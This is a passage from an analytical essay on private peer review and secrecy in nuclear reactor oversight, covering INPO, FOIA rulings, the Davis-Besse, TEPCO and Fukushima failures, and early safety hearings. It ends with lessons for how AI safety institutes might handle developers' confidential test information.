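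Peach Bottom is the most famous success of private peer review, but it involved a federal shutdown order, and the criticism drew a good deal of publicity. According to Three Mile Island Alert (2019), Austin resigned after the publication of a report in which INPO called the plant "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation".

### Measuring INPO's effect

American reactors have improved enormously since INPO began its work. The figures here are INPO's own:

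| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Share of its maximum output that a typical plant produced | 63% (early 1980s) | Over 91% (2007) |
| Automatic emergency shutdowns at a typical plant each year | 6 (early 1980s) | 0 (2007) |
| Safety systems that met the industry's 2010 goal | 79% (1990) | 97% (2006) |

Workers' collective radiation dose also fell to about a seventh of its level in the 1980s. The gains have lasted, with output by a similar measure above 93% at the end of 2024. Setbacks have included a rise in emergency shutdowns in late 2023 and early 2024, after two record-low years. INPO traced much of that rise to four systems, including the main transformers, and called for repairs across the industry.

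It is much harder to say how much of the improvement INPO caused. Every American nuclear utility joined, so there are no non-members to compare them with. Resident inspectors arrived in the same years, and operators were gaining experience with reactors that had been new to them. Even Devanney, who thinks INPO regulates far better than the NRC, attributes much of the rise in output during the 1980s to growing demand for electricity, since utilities had built too many power stations. Camacho reported that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modelled INPO's effect in 1998 and found that it led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. The results of such a model depend on its assumptions about what would have happened without INPO.

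Money is another possible cause. Place told Camacho that recovering from even a very simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million, so a company has good reason to avoid one whether or not INPO is watching. After some states opened their electricity markets to competition, utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent companies that sold power at market prices. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), the economist Catherine Hausman compared the reactors that were sold with those that were not, before and after the sales. She found that safety did not get worse at the sold reactors and improved on some measures, although many people had feared that the new owners would cut corners.

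Both groups belonged to INPO throughout, so membership alone cannot explain the difference. A more likely explanation is that the new owners lost revenue whenever a reactor stopped, and much of what keeps a reactor running also keeps it safe. The new owners may still have improved their plants by taking INPO's advice, but it would be wrong to credit INPO with all of the improvement in the table.

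A researcher could learn more by checking whether plants improve faster after a bad grade, or whether a bad grade predicts later trouble, but anyone outside the industry would need the grades to do this. Outsiders have the same difficulty judging progress toward INPO's current goal of halving the number of "consequential events", its term for precursors of more serious ones. In January 2025 INPO wrote that this was "proving to be challenging". A year later Place told Gallier that the industry had beaten its annual targets every year. Both statements could be true, but the public can't see the data needed to check.

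INPO's critics disagree about what is wrong with it. The Union of Concerned Scientists has criticised both INPO and the NRC for not inspecting some plants rigorously enough, and has asked whether a body funded by the industry can be impartial. Devanney thinks INPO is too strict. He describes it as a bloated monopoly controlled by the big utilities, which have little reason to welcome new competitors, and complains that it pursues safety regardless of cost. He would let plants choose among rival inspection firms that their insurers accept.

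The worry about money is reasonable, although the Peach Bottom case suggests that members will act against a fellow member when they feel threatened. Devanney's proposal risks letting plants shop for the most lenient inspector their insurer would accept. His point about competitors matters more now that INPO has some.

### Startups that hesitate to join

When Camacho asked the companies in the Energy Department's reactor pilot programme about INPO in April 2026, few gave a clear answer. Oklo hoped to join INPO's programme for reactor suppliers as early as that year. Aalo Atomics thought it was "too early" to commit fully because it didn't yet know how the NRC would oversee very small commercial reactors. Last Energy and Deep Fission left the possibility open. Two others replied without saying whether they would join, and two did not reply.

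INPO was doing better with the rest of the new industry. Eleven reactor vendors were in the supplier programme, and INPO had signed non-disclosure agreements with seven more companies. But the supplier programme is mainly for exchanging experience, and joining it does not commit a company to letting a team of rivals grade a plant it operates.

The startups have some good reasons to wait. INPO built its methods around large conventional reactors with hundreds of staff, and some of those methods may make little sense for a small reactor with a handful of operators. Place acknowledged to Gallier that the startups also have designs to protect, which Ellis's utilities did not.

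Startups' incentives also differ from the utilities'. An accident at a startup's first reactor could cost the owners of more than 90 existing reactors a great deal, while the startup can lose no more than its investors have put in. Until it has a plant to insure, it has little to fear from NEIL. Scott Morris, a former NRC official who now works as a consultant, told Camacho that newcomers, who have not seen what INPO does for reliability, are more likely to see it as red tape.

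## Who may read the reports, and what the public loses

A nuclear plant's neighbours can't read INPO's evaluations or some other documents about the plant. The NRC itself withholds some material, and outsiders are much more likely to see the commercial secrets in it than the security details.

### Trade secrets and security plans

A company that wants to keep part of a submission out of the public file makes a claim under an NRC regulation, 10 CFR 2.390. It marks the passages and swears an affidavit addressing whether it actually keeps the information secret and whether publication would be likely to cause it substantial competitive harm. It normally also files a redacted copy for the public. NRC staff can reject the claim. Even if they accept that the information is a commercial secret, the regulation requires the agency to weigh the company's interest against the public's right to understand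 the basis for the NRC's decision.

The NRC uses the term "safeguards information" for unclassified details of how plants protect themselves, such as their security plans and equipment. To read it, a person must be trustworthy and have a "need to know".

Challengers at a hearing can sometimes see both kinds of material under a protective order from the judges. Their lawyers and experts promise in writing not to reveal it, even to the people they represent.

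A dispute over the Catawba plant in South Carolina tested how far such access goes. In 2003 Duke Energy asked to try out four fuel assemblies made partly from weapons-grade plutonium, and a citizens' group, the Blue Ridge Environmental Defense League, objected. Its lawyer, Diane Curran, and its expert, Edwin Lyman, both had higher security clearances than they needed. Under a protective order, they read Duke's plan for guarding the new fuel. They then asked for the confidential parts of security orders the NRC had issued that year, which covered, among other things, the kind of attack a plant must be able to repel. The group argued that without them it would have to guess what standard Duke had to meet.

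The licensing board agreed with the group, but in February 2004 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2004) overruled it. The commissioners held that a challenger needs to know only what is indispensable to its case. They considered the security orders dispensable because NRC staff didn't intend to judge Duke's plan against them either. They told licensing boards to give the staff considerable deference in similar disputes. They also reversed an order letting Curran and Lyman attend a closed meeting between Duke and NRC staff. The staff had already cancelled the meeting in response to that order.

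The commissioners worried that every extra person who held the information, however well vetted, made a leak more likely. This is a fair reason to keep the list of readers short. But NRC staff are usually a party to these hearings, so deferring to them lets one side largely decide what the other side may read.

### General Electric's Reed report

In 1975 General Electric (GE) completed the Reed report, a 713-page internal study of its boiling water reactor that included criticisms of the reactor's safety. GE's managers mentioned it in very general terms to the NRC's chairman and another commissioner over lunch at San Francisco airport. Its general nature became public the following February, when three GE engineers who had resigned in protest over safety told Congress about it. Within days, two NRC staff members read it at GE's offices. They found no new safety concerns, and the NRC didn't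 take a copy.

In 1978 an opponent of Black Fox, a proposed plant in Oklahoma, asked to use the report to question GE's witnesses, and the licensing board issued a subpoena. GE settled by giving the lawyers and their consultants excerpts under a protective order and giving the board the whole report in confidence. Citizens' groups then requested the report under the Freedom of Information Act, which entitles anyone to federal agencies' records unless an exemption applies. GE relied on Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information.

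The commissioners decided in October 1980 to release the report, though they split evenly on whether this would make similar documents harder to get in future. Two of them published their disagreement in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Addendum to October 9, 1980 Decision on Certified Question* (1980). Joseph Hendrie said the release broke the agency's promise of confidentiality and predicted that the NRC would have to go to court for information that companies used to hand over. Peter Bradford replied that the promise had always depended on the report containing commercial secrets, and nobody at the NRC now thought it did. He also doubted that GE had cooperated voluntarily, since the board would very likely have enforced the subpoena.

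GE sued. In *General Electric Company v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Posner (1984), writing for a federal appeals court, agreed with much of the NRC's position. He held that the report was a government record, despite the protective order, because the board had demanded it for use in a formal proceeding, and that embarrassment was not the kind of competitive harm that justified secrecy. But the NRC had dismissed GE's claim of competitive harm in one short sentence, without mentioning the company's evidence, so the court sent the case back for a better explanation. By then the report was almost ten years old, and Posner remarked that GE might already have won through delay.

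Bradford was more persuasive about what had happened, but Hendrie had identified a real incentive. NRC staff had read the report in 1976 without creating a record that the public could request. GE's legal trouble began when a licensing board obtained a copy, so a cautious company would conclude that it should let the regulator read documents without giving it copies.

### Reading INPO's reports without keeping them

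Under arrangements GAO described in 1991, INPO let the NRC see its plant evaluations on condition that the NRC published nothing from them without INPO's consent. Resident inspectors had to read each evaluation of their plant and record that they had done so. They checked whether its results were broadly consistent with the NRC's own, and whether the utility had told the NRC about every significant safety issue INPO had found. But they were not allowed to take possession of the report, copy it for colleagues or use it as a basis for regulatory action.

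As an exception, if a report raised a question that could substantially affect safety in the short term, an inspector could ask the utility what it had done about it, provided a senior official agreed. NRC staff couldn't name a case in which reading an evaluation had led to this. They said that INPO's findings were very general and that inspectors usually knew about the serious problems already.

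The duty to read every evaluation began only in August 1990. Earlier that year, a House subcommittee had complained that NRC staff had not reviewed some INPO reports on the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire before it received a full-power licence.

The official reason for keeping the two programmes apart was to protect the independence of NRC inspections. The ban on taking copies probably had a legal advantage too. NRC staff told GAO that they would release a report in their possession if the Freedom of Information Act required it, whatever their agreement with INPO said. But courts had held that access alone does not make a document a government record, so a requester cannot use the Act to obtain an evaluation that stays at the plant.

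Besides the argument about staff candour, INPO's officials told GAO that publicity would make utilities defensive and might lead them to concentrate on meeting the legal minimum. This second argument has some force, because a public list of the ways a plant fell short of excellence could make a good plant look worse than it was.

Secrecy also had a drawback unrelated to candour. According to GAO, the NRC dropped about 12 public safety notices over two years because INPO had already warned the industry. The NRC was issuing about 90 notices a year, so it dropped roughly one in sixteen of those it would otherwise have issued. In February 1990, for example, NRC staff were drafting a notice about incorrectly set relief valves at three plants, a fault that could disable a safety system. They abandoned the draft when INPO sent out its own report.

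The public could usually find the basic facts of each event in the plant's own report to the NRC, but not that the NRC thought the same problem might exist elsewhere, which is what somebody living near another plant would want to know. Publishing the notice would have done little harm and wouldn't have exposed anything that a plant worker had told INPO in confidence.

### The Critical Mass case

The NRC held copies of INPO's reports on events that could recur at other plants. In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, an anti-nuclear group founded by Ralph Nader, requested them. The NRC refused under Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act.

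At the time, courts followed a test from a 1974 case about businesses in national parks. An agency could withhold commercial information if releasing it was likely to make such information harder for the government to get, or to cause substantial competitive harm to its supplier. INPO's reports fit this test poorly, because the NRC conceded that it had ample authority to make utilities produce them, and utilities barely competed with one another.

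The case went back and forth between courts for years. In 1991 an appeals panel asked for testimony from "working-level employees" about how much confidentiality affected their willingness to speak to INPO's analysts. Their testimony could have tested INPO's claim that candour depends on confidentiality, but the full appeals court set the ruling aside and changed the legal test, so the hearing never took place. The court protected the reports without deciding whether INPO's claim was true, though it may well be.

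The full court ruled for the NRC in August 1992 by seven votes to four, according to the Department of Justice's *New Leading Case Under Exemption 4* (1992). In the majority opinion in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Buckley (1992) kept the old test for information that companies must supply. He set an easier test for information they give voluntarily, which is confidential if the provider would not customarily release it to the public. He reasoned that people whose confidence the government betrays will probably refuse to cooperate again.

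The campaigners warned that agencies and companies could now conspire to keep information secret by arranging for companies to volunteer what the agency could demand. They alleged that the NRC had planned much wider compulsory reporting until INPO took on a voluntary system instead. Buckley answered that the Freedom of Information Act does not require agencies to use their powers in whatever way gives the public the most information. That is a reasonable reading of the Act, but it means agencies and companies still have an incentive to make such arrangements.

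Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who joined the Supreme Court the next year, wrote the dissent. She objected that judges would no longer ask whether a company's secrecy was reasonable, and that a company could make a whole category of information confidential just by withholding it for long enough. She also thought that INPO's reports and the NRC's response to them would show how well the agency was doing its job, the kind of thing Congress had passed the Act to reveal.

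One of Ginsburg's examples concerned silicone breast implants. The Food and Drug Administration had tried to withhold animal test results and surveys of complaints that a company had supplied voluntarily. In 1990 a district court applied the old test and ruled that these records were not exempt from disclosure. Ginsburg pointed out that a company would not customarily publish such unflattering material, so the new test would encourage agencies to fight to keep it secret.

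The Supreme Court declined to review the decision in March 1993, according to the Department of Justice's *Supreme Court Lets Critical Mass Stand* (1993).

### The Supreme Court drops the harm test

In 2019 the Supreme Court rejected the 1974 test. The Argus Leader, a newspaper in South Dakota, had asked for figures on food stamp spending at individual shops. According to Justia's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), retailers customarily keep these figures private, and the government had long promised to do the same. The Court held that this made the figures confidential, even without proof that releasing them would cause substantial competitive harm.

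The vote was six to three, according to SCOTUSblog's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Ginsburg, dissented in part and would still have required some genuine harm to the owner's business.

| Ruling | Information a company volunteers | Information a company must supply |
|---|---|---|
| National parks case (1974) | Confidential if release would probably reduce the flow of information or cause substantial competitive harm | Same test |
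| Critical Mass (1992) | Confidential if the company would not customarily release it | 1974 test |
| Argus Leader (2019) | Confidential if the owner keeps it private and the government has promised privacy | Same test |

The Court did not decide whether the government's promise is essential. The Justice Department advises agencies that a promise can be express or implied, as summarised in the training slides *Exemption 4* (2024). Private information can also qualify without a promise if the government gave no sign that it would publish, so the company has the advantage when neither side mentions publication.

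Congress had meanwhile restored a version of the harm requirement. A 2016 amendment allows an agency to withhold a record only if it reasonably foresees that release would harm an interest the exemption protects. In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), a federal appeals court in New York took this to mean harm to the submitter's commercial or financial interests. The government won that case, and a company with a valuable product can usually describe a harm of this kind.

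The Reed report would probably stay secret under the 2019 test, because GE had kept it private and the licensing board had accepted it in confidence. The report was an internal study of a product's weaknesses, including some that affected safety. The closest modern equivalent would be an AI developer's private assessment of its own model.

### What CAISI could withhold

Because CAISI works by agreement, the information it receives is more fully voluntary than INPO's reports were. Suppose a developer gives it an unpublished list of weaknesses in a new model's safeguards, under an agreement that promises confidentiality. The list would almost certainly be exempt from release, even if the weaknesses were serious and the developer had not fixed them, because Exemption 4 has no exception for public safety. CAISI's staff could also be prosecuted for publishing the list, since the Trade Secrets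 Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose confidential business information without legal authority.

CAISI's own test results may be harder to withhold, because Exemption 4 covers information "obtained from a person" outside the federal government, and CAISI's staff produce the results themselves. In 2010 a federal appeals court ruled that the Federal Reserve could not use the exemption to withhold details of its loans to banks, because it had generated those details itself. A journalist seeking CAISI's test scores could make the same argument.

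CAISI might have several grounds for withholding test results. A result might reveal something the developer had supplied in confidence, such as how a safeguard works. Other exemptions protect internal advice and classified information, which could cover much of the testing for weapons risks. Some federal laboratories work with companies under cooperative research and development agreements. If CAISI used one, a separate statute would let it withhold the results for up to five years, provided they would have counted as confidential if the company had supplied them.

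Some material might never become a government record. A developer can let CAISI's testers query a model remotely, or show them documents on its own computers, and keep all the files. This is good for security, since any extra copy could be stolen, but it leaves little for a later auditor to examine unless the testers keep good notes. When GAO reviewed the NRC's dealings with INPO, its auditors could at least examine the INPO documents in the NRC's files.

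Forcing developers to submit material would not by itself make it public. Before 2019 it would have helped, because to keep the material confidential a developer would usually have had to show that release would cause substantial competitive harm, and Posner's ruling suggests that embarrassment would not have counted. Now the same test applies to compelled and volunteered information. Compulsion still lets the government set the terms. A developer can walk away if CAISI insists on publishing, but a regulator with legal powers can announce in advance what it will publish and still require the company to submit the information. The NRC already does this with reports of events at plants.

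Legislators can also require disclosure to the government but not to the public. California's 2025 frontier AI law requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state but exempts those reports from the state's public records act. From 2027, the state must publish an anonymised annual summary of the reports. The FRONTIER Act, a US bill, has its own redaction rules.

CAISI could improve matters without new powers. Much depends on what the government promises at the start, so CAISI's agreements could protect the technical details while reserving the right to publish a short conclusion. Some developers might refuse even that, but their refusal would be informative if CAISI were free to disclose it.

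### The British rules

AISI is part of a government department, so the UK's Freedom of Information Act 2000 applies to it. Section 43 lets the department withhold trade secrets and information whose release would be likely to damage someone's commercial interests. But officials must still release the information unless the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure.

Section 41 gives developers firmer protection. It covers information that the department obtained from someone else, if that person could successfully sue for breach of confidence over its disclosure. There is no separate public interest test, but officials still have to consider the public interest because it can be a defence to such a claim. In *Lion Laboratories v Evans* (1984), the Court of Appeal allowed a newspaper to publish leaked internal documents that cast doubt on the accuracy of a company's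 breath-testing machines, which the police were using to prosecute drivers.

Section 41 is a poor fit for AISI's own test results, because AISI creates them. The department would more likely rely on section 43 or the national security exemption. Both require officials to weigh the public interest, but officials need not do this for anything that came from the intelligence agencies. Anyone refused information can complain to the Information Commissioner, who can order the department to release it. Either side can then appeal to a tribunal.

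A British requester can therefore argue that the public needs to know about a dangerous fault, an argument that makes no difference under Exemption 4. The argument would probably fail if the requester wanted a method for defeating a model's safeguards, since publishing that could do a lot of harm. It is more likely to succeed if the requester wanted AISI's conclusion about whether a model had a serious fault when the developer released it.

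## Where private review of reactors failed and what outsiders found

People with full access to reactors sometimes missed serious faults, or knew about them and kept quiet. Outsiders showed several times that officials were more confident about reactor safety than their evidence allowed. Supporters of confidential review can argue that nuclear safety owed little to the public, because engineers and inspectors found the faults while protesters held up the work. This is about half right, since neighbours and campaigners rarely discovered a broken part in a particular plant and could hardly have done so from outside.

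### Davis-Besse in 1985

On 9 June 1985, the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio lost both its main and backup supplies of feedwater, the water that carries heat away from the reactor. Several pieces of equipment failed, and operators made mistakes. Staff restored the flow in time to prevent damage to the core.

The NRC had known about part of the problem since 1979, when it recommended that the utility install a third backup pump. According to GAO, the agency gave the utility time to consider alternatives, and the failures happened before the pump was in place. An NRC team had examined the plant in July and August 1984. Such teams had six to ten experienced inspectors, who looked at how managers controlled work such as maintenance and training. The team did not detect the potential for the equipment failures that followed.

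INPO's evaluations had a similar focus, and both programmes seem to have assumed that a well-managed plant would have sound equipment. In 1982 the NRC had cut its own team inspections from ten a year to between three and six, because INPO was doing similar but more comprehensive ones. NRC staff who had accompanied INPO thought its work effective. But the NRC's teams were also supposed to judge how good INPO was, so the cut weakened that check too.

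The NRC then switched to inspections that follow one safety system from design through testing. If inspectors find a fault, they look for the management failure behind it. Working in this order is probably better, but it didn't give the NRC much power over bad management itself. Understanding Society's *Organizational factors and nuclear power plant safety* (2022) argues that the agency has almost no ability to enforce safety culture standards, partly because safety culture is hard to measure and to include in risk calculations.

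### The hole in the reactor head

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant were repairing a cracked nozzle, one of the tubes that pass through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, when the nozzle tipped to one side. They looked closer and found a pineapple-sized cavity where boric acid from leaking cooling water had eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick still held back the reactor's water, and it had begun to bulge and crack. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) called this the most serious safety issue at an American plant since Three Mile Island. The NRC's preliminary analysis estimated that the lid would have failed within another two to thirteen months of operation.

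The NRC's resident inspectors had seen signs of trouble for years. Unexplained leakage had been about 0.06 gallons a minute until 1998. After a repair in 1999 it settled at two to four times that rate, but the legal limit was 1 gallon a minute, so nobody investigated it closely. Plant staff cleaned boric acid off the building's air coolers 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001. Acid also clogged the radiation monitors hundreds of times, and their filters collected rust. Inspectors described this as a "distraction to plant personnel". A company official said he had shown one inspector photographs of rust-coloured acid on the lid in 2000. The inspector didn't remember them, but said they would not have seemed significant at the time.

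Specialists elsewhere in the NRC might have understood these signs, but the inspectors did not know enough to alert them. The regional office had vacancies and was busy with plants it considered worse. It regarded FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, as a "good performer", so it inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions. Greenpeace's *An American Chernobyl* (2006) used NRC documents to list the eight worst near misses since 1986, and reported that only one of the plants involved had been on the agency's "regulatory radar" beforehand. Greenpeace campaigns against nuclear power, but its count fits what GAO found at Davis-Besse.

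Outsiders had little chance of noticing the leakage and rust. Some NRC inspection reports mentioned them before 2000, but once the Reactor Oversight Process began in spring 2000, the NRC considered them too minor to include. This is a good reason to worry about the 2026 change, which will classify still more problems as minor.

FirstEnergy's own engineers had the best information. Acid had already dissolved nuts on a valve at the company's Davis-Besse plant in 1998, and in May 2001 an engineer from the plant gave a talk on the lessons, including that red or brown deposits mean serious loss of metal. The year before, staff had recorded red, lava-like acid coming from the reactor lid. According to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*, the company also put off a modification that would have made the lid easier to inspect and clean at least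 11 times. CBS News reported that Howard Bergendahl, the vice president in charge of the plant, admitted that the company "could have and should have" found the damage earlier.

The NRC nearly forced the discovery a few weeks sooner. In August 2001, after finding dangerous cracks at another plant, it asked the owners of vulnerable reactors to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or justify waiting. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until the end of March. NRC staff drafted a shutdown order but then accepted a compromise date of 16 February. The agency's inspector general, its internal watchdog, concluded that the NRC had allowed the delay largely to save the company money.

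The commissioners rejected this unanimously. In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, their chairman, Meserve (2003), replied that the expert staff had all agreed there was no significant safety concern about the nozzles, and that the cracks turned out to be within the range they had predicted. He called it "Monday-morning quarterbacking" to judge them by a hole that nobody at the NRC knew about. He had a point about the hole, but GAO's consultants found that the NRC had underestimated the risk of waiting, and that even its low estimate exceeded what the agency generally accepted. The NRC (2004) complained that GAO's draft lacked balance, but Meserve had already conceded that the staff, who took more than a year to write down their reasons, should have done so sooner.

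INPO had access to Davis-Besse too. Lochbaum (2008), an engineer at the Union of Concerned Scientists, argued that INPO must have failed there, since a declining plant falls below INPO's standards before it breaks the NRC's rules. His argument doesn't show whether INPO's teams missed the corrosion or complained without result, as they did for two years at Peach Bottom. To examine the NRC's part, Lochbaum could file a Freedom of Information request for its documents, as Ideastream's *Regulating the NRC* (2002) reported, but he had no such right to INPO's evaluations. As a result, the NRC's failure is notorious while INPO's is mostly inferred, which may have left INPO with a better reputation than it deserves. Ellis, INPO's former head, wrote in his lecture slides that self-regulation is "not perfect and not sufficient".

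### Three reviewers with the same records

Davis-Besse's own engineers, the NRC and INPO all watched over the plant. How much protection three layers of review provide depends on whether the reviewers make the same mistakes.

If each of three reviewers has a 30% chance of missing a certain kind of fault, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%.

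Now suppose all three reviewers rely on the company's records, and the records omit the fault 25% of the time, in which case all three miss it. When the records do show the fault, each reviewer overlooks it about 6.7% of the time, so each one's overall miss rate is still 30%. But the chance that all three miss it is now about 25%, roughly nine times as high as before. If gaps in the records caused every miss, that chance would be 30%.

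A fourth reviewer who reads the same records would hardly help. A much worse reviewer, who misses half of all faults but has an independent source of evidence, would cut the share of faults that every reviewer misses from 25% to 12.5%. This is a strong argument for admitting outsiders even when they know less than the insiders.

In 1993 industry groups told the NRC that routine checks for acid deposits would reveal a leaking nozzle well before the damage became dangerous. An NRC task force later found that the agency had accepted this without verifying that plants did the checks properly. In 2000 paperwork at the Davis-Besse plant recorded that workers had cleaned the reactor lid "without deviations", though they had left some acid on it. Both resident inspectors had assumed, or said they would have assumed, that the company would deal with the lid before restarting. In 2006 FirstEnergy's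 nuclear subsidiary, which ran the plant, accepted responsibility for false statements to the NRC about the lid and agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution.

### TEPCO's inspection records

Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) falsified its records more systematically. On 3 July 2000 an employee of a General Electric subsidiary that inspected TEPCO's reactors told the Japanese government in a letter that TEPCO had falsified reports about cracks at the Fukushima Daiichi plant. The employee gave their real name. The next day the ministry responsible for nuclear safety asked TEPCO to check. TEPCO said it could not confirm the problem.

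Government inspectors visited in September and found nothing. According to Modern Power Systems' *GE's involvement*, some sources said that TEPCO had destroyed the inspection records and repaired the equipment. *Agency named Tepco informant* (The Japan Times, 2002) cites sources as saying that the regulator sent TEPCO more documents in December, including the informant's name and signature. This broke the government's policy on protecting informants. TEPCO did not give its formal answer until the following August, according to its *Outline of Related Events*.

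The investigation made progress once the regulator had another source of evidence. The regulator stayed in touch with the informant, who told it about a further case, and asked General Electric for details. In May 2002 General Electric told TEPCO there might be 24 more suspect cases. On 29 August the regulator and TEPCO announced 29 cases in all, most of them involving cracks. TEPCO admitted that in one case an English report mentioned signs of cracks but the Japanese version left them out. The company's chairman and president resigned.

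The public had learned nothing for two years. NS Energy reported that the ministry appeared to have worked with TEPCO throughout that time without formally ordering inspections. *TEPCO, Credibility, and the Japanese Crisis* reports that a Japanese newspaper accused the ministry of conspiring to hide the information. Either extreme deference or a cover-up could explain the delay alone, but the disclosure of the informant's name makes deference a less convincing explanation.

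The regulator said the 29 cases posed no serious direct threat to safety, though six might have failed to meet technical requirements. TEPCO later admitted to nearly 200 falsifications between 1977 and 2002, according to Dawn's *Japan firm admits it falsified data at N-plants*. The earlier investigation had forced out the company's leaders but missed many of these cases.

### The Japanese regulator before Fukushima

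Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and officials from that ministry often took jobs with utilities when they retired. The Japan Times reported that at least 87% of the executives at TEPCO and eight other power companies gave money to the ruling party in 2001. TEPCO said these were personal gifts, which is hard to believe because executives of the same rank gave the same amount.

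On 11 March 2011 a tsunami cut the power to the cooling systems at Fukushima Daiichi, and three reactor cores melted. An independent commission appointed by the Japanese parliament reported in 2012 that the accident was man-made and resulted from collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. It found that TEPCO and the regulator had known since 2006 that a tsunami higher than the plant's ground level could knock out all its power. In 2008 TEPCO calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres, far above the plant's defences. The company gave the regulator that figure on 7 March 2011, four days before the disaster.

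Greater openness might not have been enough. At an open meeting in 2009, Yukinobu Okamura, a geologist on one of the regulator's advisory panels, asked why TEPCO had not taken account of an enormous tsunami that struck the same coast in 869. The plant kept running without a higher sea wall. The regulator could have acted on his warning, but it lacked independence, and in 2012 Japan replaced it with a new agency outside the industry ministry.

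### The accident at Leningrad in 1975

On 30 November 1975, operators at the Leningrad nuclear plant were raising the power of its first reactor after a shutdown. Power surged in one part of the core, a fuel channel burst, and radioactive material escaped. Soviet investigators learned how hard this type of reactor, the RBMK, could be to control at low power. The authorities kept the accident secret, and operators at other RBMK plants got no full account of it. Information was also harder to share because one ministry ran Leningrad and another ran Chernobyl.

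In 1983, tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania revealed a related defect. Inserting the control rods to stop the reactor could briefly raise its power. The designers told other plants about this and promised changes, but had not made them by April 1986, when the defect contributed to the explosion at Chernobyl.

Before Three Mile Island, American operators had also failed to share a warning, from an earlier event at Davis-Besse, even though state secrecy did not prevent them. But the Kemeny Commission was able to investigate the accident and publish its findings within the year. After Chernobyl, Soviet officials gave foreign experts an account that mostly blamed the operators. The International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisers were outsiders, but at first they depended on the Soviet government's evidence. They largely accepted the account in 1986, then published a substantial revision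 in 1992, when they knew more about the reactor's design.

### The emergency cooling hearings

American outsiders had their greatest technical success at a national hearing on emergency cooling systems. Every large reactor has such a system, which floods the core with water if a cooling pipe breaks. In 1970 and 1971, researchers in Idaho tested the idea on a small model, and most of the emergency water escaped through the break without reaching the simulated core. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, adopted interim rules for these systems in June 1971. Many groups objected, and the commission opened the hearing in January 1972.

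A coalition of about 60 environmental groups took part. The Union of Concerned Scientists, then a small organisation in Massachusetts, provided the coalition's technical case, and its representative Daniel Ford questioned government and industry witnesses for weeks. The campaigners had no laboratory, but they had the right to demand documents and cross-examine people under oath.

This exposed a disagreement that the agency had largely kept to itself. Members of its licensing staff had warned that the computer models were not good enough to support the interim rules. Researchers at the government's Oak Ridge laboratory in Tennessee had similar doubts, and one of them, Philip Rittenhouse, named more than two dozen experts who shared his concerns. Insiders, rather than the outsiders, had discovered the weakness, and much the same was true of the Reed report. In both cases, a public forum made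 it harder for the insiders' superiors to ignore them.

The hearing lasted 125 days and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript. In December 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission issued stricter rules that lowered the maximum permitted temperature of the fuel's metal casing from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit, limited how much of the casing could oxidise, and required companies to use cautious assumptions in their models. The agency might have tightened its rules anyway, since many of its own experts were worried, but it had defended the interim ones until the hearing.

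The campaigners were right that there was too little evidence that the emergency cooling systems would work, but their fear that the systems would fail looks less justified now. From 1978, researchers in Idaho simulated pipe breaks in a small working reactor, and the fuel stayed much cooler than the official models predicted. In 1988 the NRC began to allow more realistic calculations.

### Two studies of what an accident could do

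In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission published WASH-740, a study which estimated that a very bad reactor accident could kill 3,400 people. By 1964 companies were planning much larger reactors, and the agency asked Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York to update the study. The new worst case was about 45,000 deaths. One document compared the area that might be affected to Pennsylvania.

The agency consulted the industry and then decided not to publish. In June 1965 it told its congressional oversight committee that the consequences could be worse than estimated in 1957, but gave no figures. It released the papers in 1973, after campaigners threatened to sue under the Freedom of Information Act.

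Officials had a legitimate reason for their caution. The estimate assumed that almost everything had gone wrong, and nobody could say how likely that was, so newspaper readers might have taken 45,000 deaths as a forecast. But in 1965 Congress was deciding whether to extend the Price-Anderson Act's cap on the industry's liability, and people who might not be fully compensated had a strong claim to know how large the loss could be.

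The next big study was public, and that improved it considerably. The Reactor Safety Study, led by the nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen, was the first thorough attempt to calculate how likely reactor accidents were. The draft came out in 1974. A panel of the American Physical Society found that it had largely left out the radiation people would receive from contaminated ground in the years after an accident, and so greatly underestimated cancer deaths. The final version, in 1975, raised the estimate.

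The summary of the Reactor Safety Study compared the danger from a hundred reactors with the danger from falling meteors. The Union of Concerned Scientists attacked the comparison, and Congressman Morris Udall pressed the NRC for an independent review, which the physicist Harold Lewis led. In 1978 his group praised the study's basic method but said that its margins of error were "greatly understated" and that the group could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk figure reliable.

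The accident at Three Mile Island came two months later and began with a small leak. Rasmussen's study had ranked small leaks as a bigger danger than the large pipe breaks that dominated the cooling hearings. Lewis's group had urged the NRC to make more use of the study's methods, so it would be unfair to accuse the critics of hiding a warning. But people who read only about the discredited summary could easily have missed the study's most useful finding.

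### Weak objections and delay

Outsiders also wasted time. Opponents of one new plant said that the government should study energy conservation as an alternative, but did little to develop the argument. The Supreme Court ruled against them without dissent in a 1978 case about reactors in Vermont and Michigan. Justice William Rehnquist wrote that administrative proceedings should not be "a game or a forum to engage in unjustified obstructionism".

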